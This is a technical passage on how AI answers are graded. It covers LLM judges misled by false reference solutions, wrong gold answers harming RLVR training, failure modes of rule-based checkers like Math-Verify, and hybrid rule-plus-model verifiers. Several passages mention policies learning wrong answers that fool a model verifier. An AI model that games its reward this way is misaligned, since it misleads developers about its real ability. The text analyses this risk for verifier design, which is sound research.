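Judges marking physics answers behaved quite differently. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark 1,151 answers to questions from British school examinations and university textbooks. Most questions were worth one or two marks. GPT-3.5 had written the answers for an earlier study, and three people had marked them with access to the official answers.

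The models marked every answer three times, once without a solution, once with the official solution and once with a deliberately false one. DeepSeek-V3.2, given a separate prompt, made the false solutions by altering the official ones, for example by doubling the main value, flipping a sign, introducing a factor of ten or choosing a different option. The figures below are the average difference between the model's mark and the human mark, as a fraction of the marks available.

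| Judge | No solution | Official solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |

The official solution reduced every judge's error, though none reached the 0.051 by which individual human markers differed from the agreed mark. The false solution increased error by far more than the official one reduced it. For GPT-5.2, it nearly tripled the error compared with having no solution.

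These averages don't distinguish strict errors from lenient ones, but Yeadon and colleagues also give separate results for the 652 answers that earned full marks from the human markers. A judge can only be too strict with those. On average, judges withheld 4% to 12% of the marks for these answers when given no solution or the official one, and 29% to 60% when given a false one. On five questions worth several marks, all five judges given false solutions gave a full-mark answer zero.

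GPT-3.5 wrote its answers without seeing the false solution, so few of them are likely to contain the same mistake, as with Krumdick and colleagues' altered references. The study could therefore hardly detect leniency towards wrong answers that match the false solution.

Judges given the false solution marked much too strictly, but they still tended to give better answers more marks. The rank correlation between Claude Opus 4.5's marks and the human marks was 0.885 with the official solution and 0.719 with the false one (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

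### Why judges overrule some wrong references and follow others

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The physics judges graded responses written independently of the false solution. These correspond to the original answers in the swap experiment, and GPT-4o rejected over 90% of those too. GPT-4o departed from the false reference mainly when a response repeated it, and the physics study had no responses written to repeat it.

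The judge's belief is also stronger in some tasks than in others. A model can remember that Shere Khan is Mowgli's enemy, but it has to do the calculation to notice that a force is twice what it should be. The physics judges gave a mark without writing out any working, so they had little opportunity to check. A doubled value also looks about as believable as the correct one. This makes the false solutions resemble plausible swaps, which most of the judges that Lee and colleagues tested followed fairly well.

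Reasoning should help if missing calculations are the problem. When Yeadon and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to work step by step, its error with false solutions dropped from 0.369 to 0.253. But DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that reasons before it answers, had an error of 0.391 with the usual prompt. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that it may have used its reasoning to elaborate its comparison with the false solution instead of checking the physics.

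The physics study's prompts also differed. The prompt with a solution told the judge to mark answers against it and to "be strict about what earns credit", though it allowed credit for other methods that were clearly correct. The prompt without a solution asked the judge to assess scientific correctness. The judge may therefore have deferred to the solution partly because the prompt told it to. Similarly, an instruction made GPT-4o rely more on swapped references.

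The models were also of different generations. GPT-5, which followed swapped references most closely, is nearer in age to the physics judges than GPT-4o is. Recent judges may well be more likely to cause problems by accepting a wrong reference than by rejecting a correct one. Stronger instructions to follow the reference would make judges reject fewer correct references, but would probably also make them accept more wrong ones.

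### When the reference lists only some of the right answers

A correct reference can still cause errors if it omits other right answers, because the judge rejects those answers when they don't match it. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* reports that a judge with references made 66 strict errors and 5 lenient ones on 624 answers to open questions. Right answers missing from the references explain most of this imbalance.

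The same paper measured error rates on another 998 answers that five systems gave to general knowledge questions. Annotators checked 400 of them against the facts without seeing the references. A judge that returned only right or wrong accepted about 2.7% of wrong answers and rejected about 19.8% of right ones.

The dataset's own labels, which record whether people judged that an answer agreed with the reference, have the same bias. An estimated 30% of the answers labeled wrong are factually right, while only about 4% of those labeled right are wrong. Some references had gone out of date.

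Better prompts can't supply an answer that is missing from the references. The dataset counted 26 of the earlier answers as wrong, but annotators found them to be right. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers an average score of about 0.3, while judges that also had retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

This led the researchers to a grader called FactForm. It searches Wikipedia using only the question, so that the response cannot influence the search, and condenses the results into a short note. A response that matches a reference normally gets full credit. Otherwise, the judge consults the note, and if that doesn't settle the matter, it usually falls back on its own knowledge. On the 400 checked answers, the shortfall on right answers fell from 0.198 to 0.082, but the average score of wrong answers rose from 0.027 to 0.073. This trade-off is good for a benchmark meant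 to produce accurate scores, but less attractive for a training reward, because credit for wrong answers nearly triples.

References also fail to cover every right answer when the question allows a range of values, because a single value doesn't specify how much rounding or estimation to allow. Yeadon and colleagues counted the physics answers on which all five judges contradicted the human markers. Giving the judges the official solution reduced the number of worthless answers with unanimous full marks from 13 to 2, but the number of fully correct answers with unanimous zeros rose from 9 to 12. That rise is small enough to be chance, but the solution clearly did not eliminate this kind of error. Without the solution, the judges had already given zero to an answer of 9.361 yards where the textbook has 9.4, and to a reasonable estimate of how many books fit in a library. Software also rejects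 correct answers when it fails to recognise two forms of the same answer.

### Wrong gold answers in training

A wrong gold answer leads a grader to reject right answers and accept the wrong answer that matches it, so GRPO trains the model to give that wrong answer more often and right answers less often.

Shao and colleagues had reported in 2025 that this hardly mattered. A model trained entirely on wrong gold answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of the supposedly wrong gold answers and found that 8 were actually right. They therefore re-checked the whole set in several steps:

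1. GPT-5 Pro looked for all the valid answers to each problem, since the original key often listed only one.
2. A program compared each supposedly wrong gold answer with these valid answers.
3. GPT-5 checked the ones that the program had not matched, in case they were equivalent but written differently.
4. The researchers inspected 100 of GPT-5's verdicts by hand, revised its prompt where they found mistakes, and repeated the process with a fresh sample. The final sample contained no errors, which puts the error rate below about 3%.

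Removing 16.4% of the data left 12,769 problems whose gold answers were actually wrong. So the earlier experiment had included many correct rewards, partly because its answer key was incomplete.

Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on the cleaned set of wrong answers. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on competition problems. Training on a mix of right and wrong gold answers caused smaller losses, starting at 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong.

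The wrong gold answers were mistakes the same model had made before training, so it could easily reproduce them. Its average reward was about two and a half times as high as it was with correct gold answers. A developer watching only the reward would have thought training was going unusually well.

Even so, the model still did better than the untrained model on single attempts, but no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. This fits Yue and Vance's finding that specific wrong answers mostly don't carry over to new questions, but the form of an answer does. When the trained model had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training, by up to 6.1 points.

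Training on random integers as gold answers was worse and left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained one. A policy will rarely match a random integer, so most questions would give no signal. The occasional match may have done the harm, since a single accepted response in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about +3.9.

Other experiments have found much more tolerance of bad rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. Reversing a reward gives credit to every wrong answer to that question, whereas the wrong gold answers here rewarded a single mistake that the policy was already inclined to make. The results also depend on the model, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

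Changing the training algorithm did not solve the problem. Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO with half the gold answers wrong. One of the variants corrects for noisy rewards, and they gave it the true error rate. None consistently beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind GRPO trained with correct answers.

Correcting human mistakes in the gold answers improved models trained on BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with the database queries that answer them. The policy writes a query and earns a reward if that query returns the same result as the gold query. In a sample of 600 questions, one researcher proposed corrections, another verified them and a third settled disagreements. They corrected errors in 372 questions (62%). Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected sample than when trained on the original. Other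 people had already corrected the errors in the test set.

This shows the benefit of repairing labels for database queries. The mathematics experiment compared wrong answers with right ones but did not repair an answer key with naturally occurring errors. Its re-checking procedure would also need more care if used to repair one. When GPT-5 Pro wrongly judged an answer to be valid, the experiment lost only one problem from its set of wrong answers, but in a real answer key the same mistake would create a new wrong gold answer.

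## Rule-based answer checkers

Even when a gold answer is correct and complete, the grader still has to identify it in whatever form the response uses. Rule-based checkers take little compute and always give the same result for the same response, and most training on mathematics has used them for the reward. Their mistakes are mostly false negatives.

### From response to verdict

The next table shows how a typical checker processes two correct answers. One response ends with a boxed 0.5 where the gold answer is 1/2, and the other with a boxed 90° where the gold answer is π/2.

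| Step | Gold answer 1/2 | Gold answer π/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the final answer | 0.5 | 90° |
| Normalise it | 0.5 | 90 |
| Parse both answers | decimal 0.5, fraction 1/2 | integer 90, expression π/2 |
| Compare as text | different | different |
| Compare as numbers | equal | 90 and 1.571, different |
| Compare by algebra | not needed | 90 − π/2 is not 0 |
| Verdict | accept | reject |

A checker that only compared text would have rejected both answers. The numeric test accepts the first, but the second is still rejected because normalisation deletes the degree sign as a unit, leaving later tests with no indication that the 90 was an angle. A programmer could add a rule to convert degrees to radians, but would need similar rules for every other unit.

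**Finding the answer.** Prompts usually tell the model to put its final answer in a box, using a command from LaTeX, the notation in which models write mathematics. Some checkers look for other markers. The reward parser in PyTorch's reinforcement learning library takes the response's answer from between answer tags and the gold answer from a box in the reference solution. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a widely used open-source checker, tries a list of text patterns in order, from very specific answer formats to very general ones. It starts with the last match in the response and normally returns the first match it can parse. If it can't parse the boxed answer, it may therefore grade another expression from the working. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction method alone can change scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

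**Normalising and parsing.** Math-Verify then removes formatting commands and units, so that "10 cm" becomes 10, reduces "x = 1" to 1, converts 10% to 0.1 and repairs common LaTeX mistakes. It turns the result into an expression for SymPy, a computer algebra library. This step can damage an answer. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which compared five checkers, found that Qwen2.5's could lose the exponent from a boxed *a*². Such faults may spread, because developers copy each other's checkers. For example, ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* simplifies the Qwen2.5-Math code but keeps its core parsing logic. The Skywork team also found that parsing a gold answer directly could change it, so they boxed gold answers first.

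**Testing equality.** Math-Verify starts with quick tests, comparing the two answers as text and then as expressions, which is enough to match *a* + *b* with *b* + *a*. For numbers, it checks whether the values agree to a set precision. It can also subtract one expression from the other, simplify, and accept the answer if the difference is zero, which matches (1 − *p*²)/3 with (−*p*² + 1)/3. Simplification can take a very long time, so Math-Verify has a time limit. The Skywork team saw another checker, Prime Verifier, occasionally stall.

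### Why rules reject more than they accept

A checker normally rejects a right answer if any step fails. If each of four steps handled 97% of right answers properly, and their failures were independent, only 89% would pass. A wrong answer passes only if some step turns it into the gold answer or a test is too loose to tell them apart. This explains why Huang and colleagues measured a precision above 99% for three common checkers but an average recall of only 86%. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result on MATH-500, where a checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones.

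These rejections can noticeably lower benchmark scores. Hugging Face lists MATH scores of 8.0%, 12.9% and 13.3% from three checkers, apparently for the same responses, with Math-Verify giving the highest. A higher score probably means that the checker recognised more right answers, since rules seldom accept wrong ones. Hugging Face announced in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) that it had re-graded all 3,751 models on its public leaderboard because the earlier mathematics grading was broken.

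### Rewriting the gold answer

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured false negatives without model responses. Xin took 4,990 gold answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and rewrote them in ways that keep their mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Every rewrite is correct by construction, so every rejection is a false negative and nobody has to judge the answers.

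The audit covered a string normaliser from the DeepSeekMath code, two configurations of Math-Verify, and a cascade that compares answers as text, then as numbers, then with SymPy.

| Checker | Accepts, of the rewrites it claims to handle | Accepts, of all 31,266 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 42% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX only | 79.9% | 80% |
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 87% |
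| SymPy cascade | 87.3% | 87% |

Xin describes the first column as results on identical inputs, but it leaves out the kinds of rewrite that each checker does not claim to support. For the string normaliser, these are sets and unreduced fractions, and it rejects all of them. The second column, calculated from Xin's rejection counts, includes them, and there the string normaliser no longer leads the cascade.

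Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures. For example, it accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. These failures would be much easier to fix than a gap in its algebra. The 93.0% partly reflects the choice of test cases, since about half of all the rewrites changed only spacing or punctuation. The configuration rejected 37.2% of those rewrites, a rate that doesn't depend on their share of the test cases. The string normaliser had more trouble with conversions between fractions and decimals, such as 1/2 to 0.5, and rejected 25.4% of them.

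The SymPy cascade failed differently. It crashed or gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, including all the sets and unreduced fractions, but accepted all the others. A training program would probably give the unjudged answers no reward, just as if the cascade had rejected them, but fixing the problem would take a better parser rather than a better equality test.

These percentages are not error rates on real responses, because models don't produce the different rewrites in the proportions that Xin chose. The ranking also depends on which other programs are used with the checker. The string normaliser, which did best in the first column, rejected every boxed answer because it has no extraction step, so it needs another program to remove the box. The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, and Hugging Face recommends neither for model responses. It recommends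 using both extractors together. Its documentation lists this as the default, although Xin calls the LaTeX configuration the default. The 53.8% is therefore weak evidence of how Math-Verify performs in its recommended configuration, and a checker's score is hard to interpret without knowing its settings.

### Right answers among the rejections

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, looked at real responses instead. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times and graded the answers with Prime Verifier, which rejected about 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Grok 3 mini, then compared these responses with the gold answers and agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct.

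This figure is the share of *rejected* responses that were right, though the paper's abstract describes it as over 38% of the model's responses. The false negative rate, which is the share of right answers that were rejected, is much lower. The model gave four answers to each of 250,000 problems, or a million responses. If Prime Verifier accepted roughly the other 774,000 and these were right, it rejected about 10% of all right answers. The rate would be somewhat higher if many responses had no boxed answer.

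Xu and colleagues checked 200 of the supposedly right answers by hand and found one mistake. That supports the count of 87,000, but it doesn't show how many right answers the two models missed. Requiring both models to agree probably makes the count too low, while asking them whether an answer was "essentially correct" raises it. The paper's examples include 1.3% for a gold answer of 1.27%, which a strict examiner might reject.

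Most of the false negatives involved ordinary language in the response or the gold answer. Formatting came second and differences in notation third:

| Gold answer | Rejected response |
|---|---|
| Any odd number of participants | odd |
| 16, 3, 1, 1 | *w* = 16, *d* = 3, *a* = 1, *b* = 1 |
| 18.8° | 18.8 |
| 2:1 | 2/1 |
| (−∞, −5) | *k* < −5 |

Math-Verify rejects the last of these pairs by design. Suppose a question asks for the solution of 2*x* + 1 < *x* − 4, which is *x* < −5. Both inequalities describe the same set of numbers, so a checker that compared sets would also accept a response that merely repeated the question. To prevent this, Math-Verify by default rejects inequalities when the gold answer is an interval, including the correctly solved *x* < −5. Users can switch this off. Hugging Face also advises against repairing faulty LaTeX when the checker supplies a training reward,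 so that the model learns to write it correctly. Both choices cause some false negatives in exchange for control over what the policy learns.

False negatives do the most harm in training when the questions are hard. Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models with GRPO on 5,000 difficult problems, with eight responses to each. Early in training, Prime Verifier accepted no response for about 50% of the questions, while the language models used as graders accepted none for only 35%. The other 15% had right responses, but every reward was zero, so the policy learned nothing from them. Gupta and Joshi report that a checker's failures tend to occur together within a group of eight responses, which makes an all-zero group more likely than if the failures were independent. Part of that pattern may come from the difficulty of the question. To reduce false negatives, Xu and colleagues used a small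 language model to re-examine the rejected responses.

### Wrong answers that rules accept

The SymPy cascade in Xin's audit accepts a number *a* for the gold answer *g* if the difference is small relative to their size:

$$|a-g| \le t\,|g|, \qquad t = 0.0001.$$

An error of 1 satisfies this when *g* is at least 1/*t*, or 10,000. Xin tested the cascade on 1,287 answers that were off by one. It rejected all of them when the gold answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. It accepted 16.0% overall, but that figure depends entirely on how many of the test's gold answers are that large. For a gold answer of 2,000,000, the cascade would accept anything within 200. Off-by-one errors are common in counting problems, where the answers can be large.

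The same tolerance is too strict for other questions. One of Xu and colleagues' examples asks how long two people take to finish a job together if one would need 12 days alone and the other 14. The exact answer is 84/13, or about 6.4615 days, but the gold answer is 6.46. These differ by about 0.02%, so the cascade's numeric test would fail an answer more accurate than the gold one. No single tolerance works for both questions, so whole numbers need an exact comparison and rounded values need a tolerance that reflects how the gold answer was rounded. The three other checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

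Extraction causes a different kind of false positive, where the checker finds the gold answer in a response that gives another answer. A function in AReaL, a training system from inclusionAI, takes the last line that contains a number and accepts the response if almost any number on that line matches the gold answer. If the gold answer is 12 and the response ends with "so 5 of the 12 students passed", the function accepts it. A response that lists several candidate answers can be accepted in the same way.

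Extraction can also fail on multiple-choice questions, even though the answer is a single letter. NVIDIA's *equivalence match*, a page of grading guidance, recommends exact matching only for answers that extraction has already reduced to a standard form, such as a single letter. But its sample code looks for a single letter after "answer:" and ignores case, so it would read "Answer: a square, so C" as choice A. Hugging Face warns that its own extractor often picks up a stray A, B, C or D from the text.

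Normalisation can make different answers identical. If a checker deletes units, a response of 10 cm matches a gold answer of 10 m. If it drops exponents from both answers, *a* matches *a*². The Skywork report found higher rates of both false positives and false negatives in two of its five checkers, the original MATH checker and the one from DeepScaleR. A checker that accepts more wrong answers therefore doesn't necessarily reject fewer correct ones.

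### Units, names and sentences

Recall falls much further on science questions. Huang and colleagues measured 47% for Math-Verify on a general science dataset, and Gupta and Joshi report 35% to 58% across checkers. Computer algebra can test whether two formulas are equal, but many science answers aren't formulas.

Units are the simplest case. A response of 180 minutes is right if the gold answer is 3 hours, but a checker that deletes units compares 180 with 3 and marks the response wrong. Keeping the units helps only if the checker can convert between them. A missing unit may also be a real mistake in science, whereas a mathematics question often supplies the unit.

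Names and descriptions are harder because no calculation connects one wording with another. A substance can have a common name, a systematic name and a formula, and a rule can match them only if someone has listed them as equivalent. Whole sentences have too many possible wordings to list. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the question is which clock is right more often, one that is a minute slow or one that has stopped. The gold answer is "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often", and the response is "stopped". A reader who knows the question can see that the two answers agree, but most checkers compare them without the question.

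Developers can avoid such cases by training only on questions with easily checked answers. Xu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 such questions and, separately, on 5,000 whose right answers Prime Verifier had sometimes rejected. Prime Verifier supplied the reward in both runs. On 250 test questions with hard-to-check answers, graded by a language model, Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.0% after training on the easily checked set and 58.6% after training on the other. A second model showed a similar difference, but the two Qwen2.5-7B runs were practically equal on MATH-500. Half of the hard-to-check test came from the same collection as the second training set, so the higher score may come from familiarity with those kinds of questions, not from practice with difficult answer formats.

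## Trained verifiers and rule-plus-model hybrids

A language model can recognise many of the right answers that rules reject, because it can convert a unit or follow a paraphrase without anyone writing a rule for it. One of Huang and colleagues' examples asks at how many interior points the diagonals of a convex polygon with *n* sides cross, if no three cross at the same point. The gold answer is the binomial coefficient for choosing 4 of *n*, and the response is *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24. The two are equal, but the rule-based checker rejected the response. A model-based verifier only has to expand the coefficient to match them. Such a verifier may also accept wrong answers that rules would reject, so the benefit depends on how developers combine it with rules.

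### What a verifier reads and writes

A verifier often receives only part of the response. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, a program first extracts the final answer. The verifier then receives that answer, the gold answer and sometimes the question, with instructions to output 1 if the answers are equivalent and 0 if they aren't or if the extracted answer is nonsense. This keeps the prompt short and leaves out any working that might sway the verifier, but the verifier can't correct a mistake in the extraction.

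A generative verifier, such as the 1.5-billion-parameter General-Verifier, writes out its reasoning before its verdict. A discriminative verifier, such as xVerify, which comes in sizes including 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, outputs the verdict directly. Reasoning helps when the comparison takes several steps, such as converting 45° to radians before comparing it with π/4. But it takes more compute, and a misleading answer can distort both the reasoning and the verdict. Huang and colleagues found generative verifiers much easier to fool than discriminative ones.

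To train a generative verifier of their own, they used a method called rejection fine-tuning:

1. They took 1,000 mathematics questions from the DeepScaleR dataset and had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answer each one eight times.
2. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the gold answer.
3. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the small model they wanted to train, wrote eight judgments of its own.
4. They discarded duplicates and any judgment whose verdict differed from GPT-4o's, which left about 20,000 examples.
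5. They fine-tuned the small model on these examples.

The small model therefore learns from its own reasoning whenever it reached the right verdict, even if some of that reasoning was faulty. The answers in the training data were ordinary attempts to solve a problem, and none came from a policy that had learned to exploit a verifier.

### Accuracy on answers that rules reject

Huang and colleagues tested verifiers on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's responses to questions from four mathematics datasets. They kept only the responses that Math-Verify had not accepted, since these are the ones the usual hybrid passes to its model. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the ground truth. These verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a mixed sample of 1,000 responses (a kappa of 0.93), but they are probably less reliable on the rejected answers, which are harder to grade.

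The next table shows averages over the four datasets. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two, assuming that 17% of the rejected answers were right, which is the precision a verifier achieved by guessing at random.

| Verifier | Type | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | prompted, generative | 68% | 49% | 5% |
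| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | prompted, generative | 79% | 59% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | prompted, generative | 84% | 51% | 2% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B (their own) | trained, generative | 73% | 62% | 5% |
| General-Verifier | trained, generative | 90% | 86% | 2% |
| xVerify-0.5B | trained, discriminative | 79% | 62% | 3% |
| xVerify-3B | trained, discriminative | 90% | 78% | 2% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter General-Verifier recovered far more right answers than prompted models of 7 billion parameters, so training seems to help a great deal. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the trained verifiers also saw the question. Huang and colleagues showed the prompted models only the two answers to stop them from overthinking. Part of the improvement from 49% to 62% recall in their own verifier may come from adding the question to the prompt.

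General-Verifier did much worse on answers chosen for being hard to check. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested it on 750 responses from three models to the 250 hard-to-check questions that Xu and colleagues also tested on. They compared it with rules and with AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, which scores the quality of each response without seeing the gold answer. Its users therefore have to choose a threshold above which a response counts as right.

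| Grader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, as built into the verl training library | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Math-Verify, called directly | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| General-Verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

Here the better rule-based checker accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected fewer correct ones than General-Verifier. The two versions of Math-Verify differed by 30 points in recall, so whether rules or a model perform better can depend on the settings. The reward model accepted the most correct answers, but at that threshold it also accepted nearly half of the wrong ones.

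### A model that did worse than rules on both counts

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, report an even larger advantage for rule-based grading. They had a rule-based checker and a language model grade Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to the 500 problems in MATH-500.

| Grader | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
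|---|---|---|
| Rules | 52 | 0 |
| Language model | 81 | 168 |

The paper gives these as 10.4% and 0% for the rules and 16.2% and 33.6% for the language model. All four are shares of the 500 items, so they understate the error rates. The language model rejected 81 right answers, so at most 419 answers were wrong and its false positive rate must be at least 40%. The rate was probably much higher, because the paper elsewhere gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B an accuracy of 52.0% on MATH-500, which would leave about 240 wrong answers and a false positive rate of 70%. If the 52.0% is too low because the rules missed 52 right answers, the rate rises to nearly 90%.

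With the same correction, the rules rejected perhaps 17% to 20% of right answers. Gupta and Joshi's 10.4% for a checker on MATH-500 appears to be the uncorrected figure. If so, it is not a share of right answers either.

These counts are weak evidence about verifiers that have a gold answer. According to the paper's description of its prompts, the language model received the problem and the solution, with no mention of a gold answer, so it was judging without a reference. It accepted one answer that consisted of a miscopied version of the question followed by a long row of empty boxes. A judge that had seen the gold answer, −50, would have found nothing in that response to match it.

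The rules in this comparison weren't especially good either. In the paper's example of a false negative, the checker rejected 0.028672 because the gold answer was written as 448/15625. A simple numeric test would have shown that the two are equal.

### The errors of a hybrid

The usual hybrid checks a response with rules first. If the rules accept the response, it gets the reward. If they reject it, the model-based verifier decides. This saves compute because the model doesn't run on the easy cases.

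Suppose the rules accept a share *a* of wrong answers, and the model accepts a share *b* of the wrong answers passed to it. The hybrid then accepts

$$a + (1-a)\,b$$

of all wrong answers. Recall follows the same pattern. If the rules accept a share *R* of right answers and the model accepts a share *m* of the right answers that the rules reject, the hybrid's recall is *R* + (1 − *R*)*m*.

In an invented example, a hybrid verifier grades 400 right and 600 wrong responses. Its rules accept 86% of the right responses and 0.5% of the wrong ones. Its model then checks the responses the rules rejected, accepting 60% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones.

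| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the rules | 344 | 3 |
| Accepted by the model after the rules reject them | 34 | 30 |
| Rejected by both | 22 | 567 |
| All | 400 | 600 |

Recall rises from 86% to 94.4%, but the false positive rate rises from 0.5% to about 5.5%, and precision drops from 99% to 92%. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, wrong ones outnumbered right ones by more than ten to one, so almost half of those the model accepted were wrong, even though it accepted only one wrong answer in twenty.

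This gets worse on harder questions. If only 100 of 1,000 responses are right and the error rates stay the same, the model rescues about 8 right answers and 45 wrong ones. Hard questions are also where false negatives do the most harm in training. A verifier for hard questions therefore needs a much lower *b* than one for easy questions.

The claim, common in papers, that the rules preserve the precision of such a hybrid is true only in the sense that nearly all the answers the rules accept are correct. The rules cannot veto anything the model accepts, so if the model gives the same verdicts in the hybrid as it does alone, the hybrid accepts every response that either component would accept alone. If a policy finds a kind of wrong answer that the model always accepts, both *b* and the hybrid's false positive rate become 1 for that kind of answer.

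In Tao and colleagues' results, the better version of Math-Verify accepted no wrong answers, so a hybrid that combined it with General-Verifier would pass all of them to the model. The hybrid would therefore accept 6.3% of wrong answers, the same share as General-Verifier alone. Its recall would be at least 68.4%, and how much higher would depend on how many correct answers both graders miss.

A stricter design gives the reward only if both the rules and the model accept the answer. Its false positive rate cannot exceed that of either component, and a policy has to fool both. But it also rejects every correct answer that either component rejects. In the invented example, it would gain almost nothing, because the rules accept only 3 wrong answers. The design makes more sense when the rules are loose, for example if they accept any response whose last line contains the gold answer.

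A hybrid can also choose the grader based on the question instead of on whether the rules accept the answer, as *Self-Retrospection Distillation* does for gold answers in words. A policy then cannot get its response to a numeric question sent to the model verifier by writing something the rules cannot parse, but false negatives on numeric questions remain.

### Measured precision and recall

Huang and colleagues report an average recall of 86% for rule-based checkers, but that figure matches the results of the simplest of the three checkers, which mainly compares text. Math-Verify, which they used in the hybrids, averaged about 93% on the same responses, so the hybrids had less room for improvement than an 86% baseline would leave.

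The differences were largest on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four datasets. The last two columns of the next table convert precision and recall into numbers of accepted answers per 1,000 right answers.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 98.8% | 87.7% | 877 | 11 |
| with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.4% | 90.3% | 903 | 44 |
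| with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 95.9% | 93.3% | 933 | 40 |
| with General-Verifier | 98.0% | 97.6% | 976 | 20 |
| with xVerify-3B | 98.9% | 95.8% | 958 | 11 |

Adding the prompted 1.5-billion-parameter model meant that the verifier accepted 26 more right answers and 33 more wrong ones. With General-Verifier, it accepted 99 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones. These counts are approximate. For xVerify-3B, they include no additional wrong answers, but the paper's separate results on rejected answers imply about 9.

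Huang and colleagues say their hybrids keep precision above 98%. That largely holds on the three easier datasets, where a few results are at or slightly below 98%, but on Skywork-OR1 several of the hybrids fall to about 95%. A drop from 98.8% to 95.4% nearly quadruples the share of accepted answers that are wrong, from 1.2% to 4.6%.

The rules made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small prompted model, much more useful. Alone, it accepted only 72% to 78% of correct answers, fewer than Math-Verify on every dataset, because it tended to overthink straightforward comparisons. These mistakes no longer mattered when the rules had already accepted the straightforward answers. The rules helped General-Verifier less, raising its recall on Skywork-OR1 from 95.8% to 97.6%.

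### Training with a hybrid reward

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using eight responses per question, to test whether higher recall improves the policy. One run used Math-Verify for its reward, and others used hybrids. Mathematics scores are averages over six benchmarks. For science, they trained on WebInstruct-Verified, which also covers subjects such as finance, and tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

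| Training data | Before training | Rules | Hybrid | Model in the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
| DeepScaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | General-Verifier |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | General-Verifier |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | General-Verifier |

The first hybrid added 25.7% to the training time. Longer training with rules alone did not close the gap, so extra compute alone does not explain the improvement. On DeepScaleR, this hybrid accepted about 33 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones per 1,000 right answers, a much better trade-off than on Skywork-OR1.

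The gains all point in the same direction, but they are less certain than the averages suggest. Each score comes from the best checkpoint of a run, and the paper appears to report one run for each setting. AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, accounts for more than a third of the 2.3-point average gain, with its score rising from 15.3 to 20.4. Without it, the average gain is 1.7 points. The 3.6-point gain on GPQA-Diamond equals about seven of its 198 questions.

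The science result is still plausible because the rules missed more correct answers there. Math-Verify's recall was 47% on WebInstruct-Verified, compared with over 93% on DeepScaleR, so more than half of the correct answers on WebInstruct-Verified received no reward. The policy trained with rules still improved by 5 points, presumably by learning from the rest. The hybrid mainly lets the policy learn from questions whose answers rarely take a form that rules can handle.

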